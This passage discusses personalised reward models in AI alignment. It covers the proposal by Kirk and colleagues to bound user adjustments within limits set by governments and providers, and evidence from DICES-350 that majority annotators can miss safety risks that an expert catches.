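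If a user enjoys abuse of a minority, an accurate personalised reward model will score abusive responses highly. Kirk and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that users should be able to adjust a model only within bounds set by governments and the model's provider. The system would then pick the response with the highest personal score from those acceptable for any user.

Someone still has to set limits on personalised responses, and those limits apply a single standard to people who disagree. The limits matter most for offensiveness and safety, which are among the subjects annotators disagree about most. But annotators can be mistaken about some of these questions. The safety expert in DICES-350 often saw dangers that most annotators had missed, and a model personalised to those annotators would have failed to flag them.
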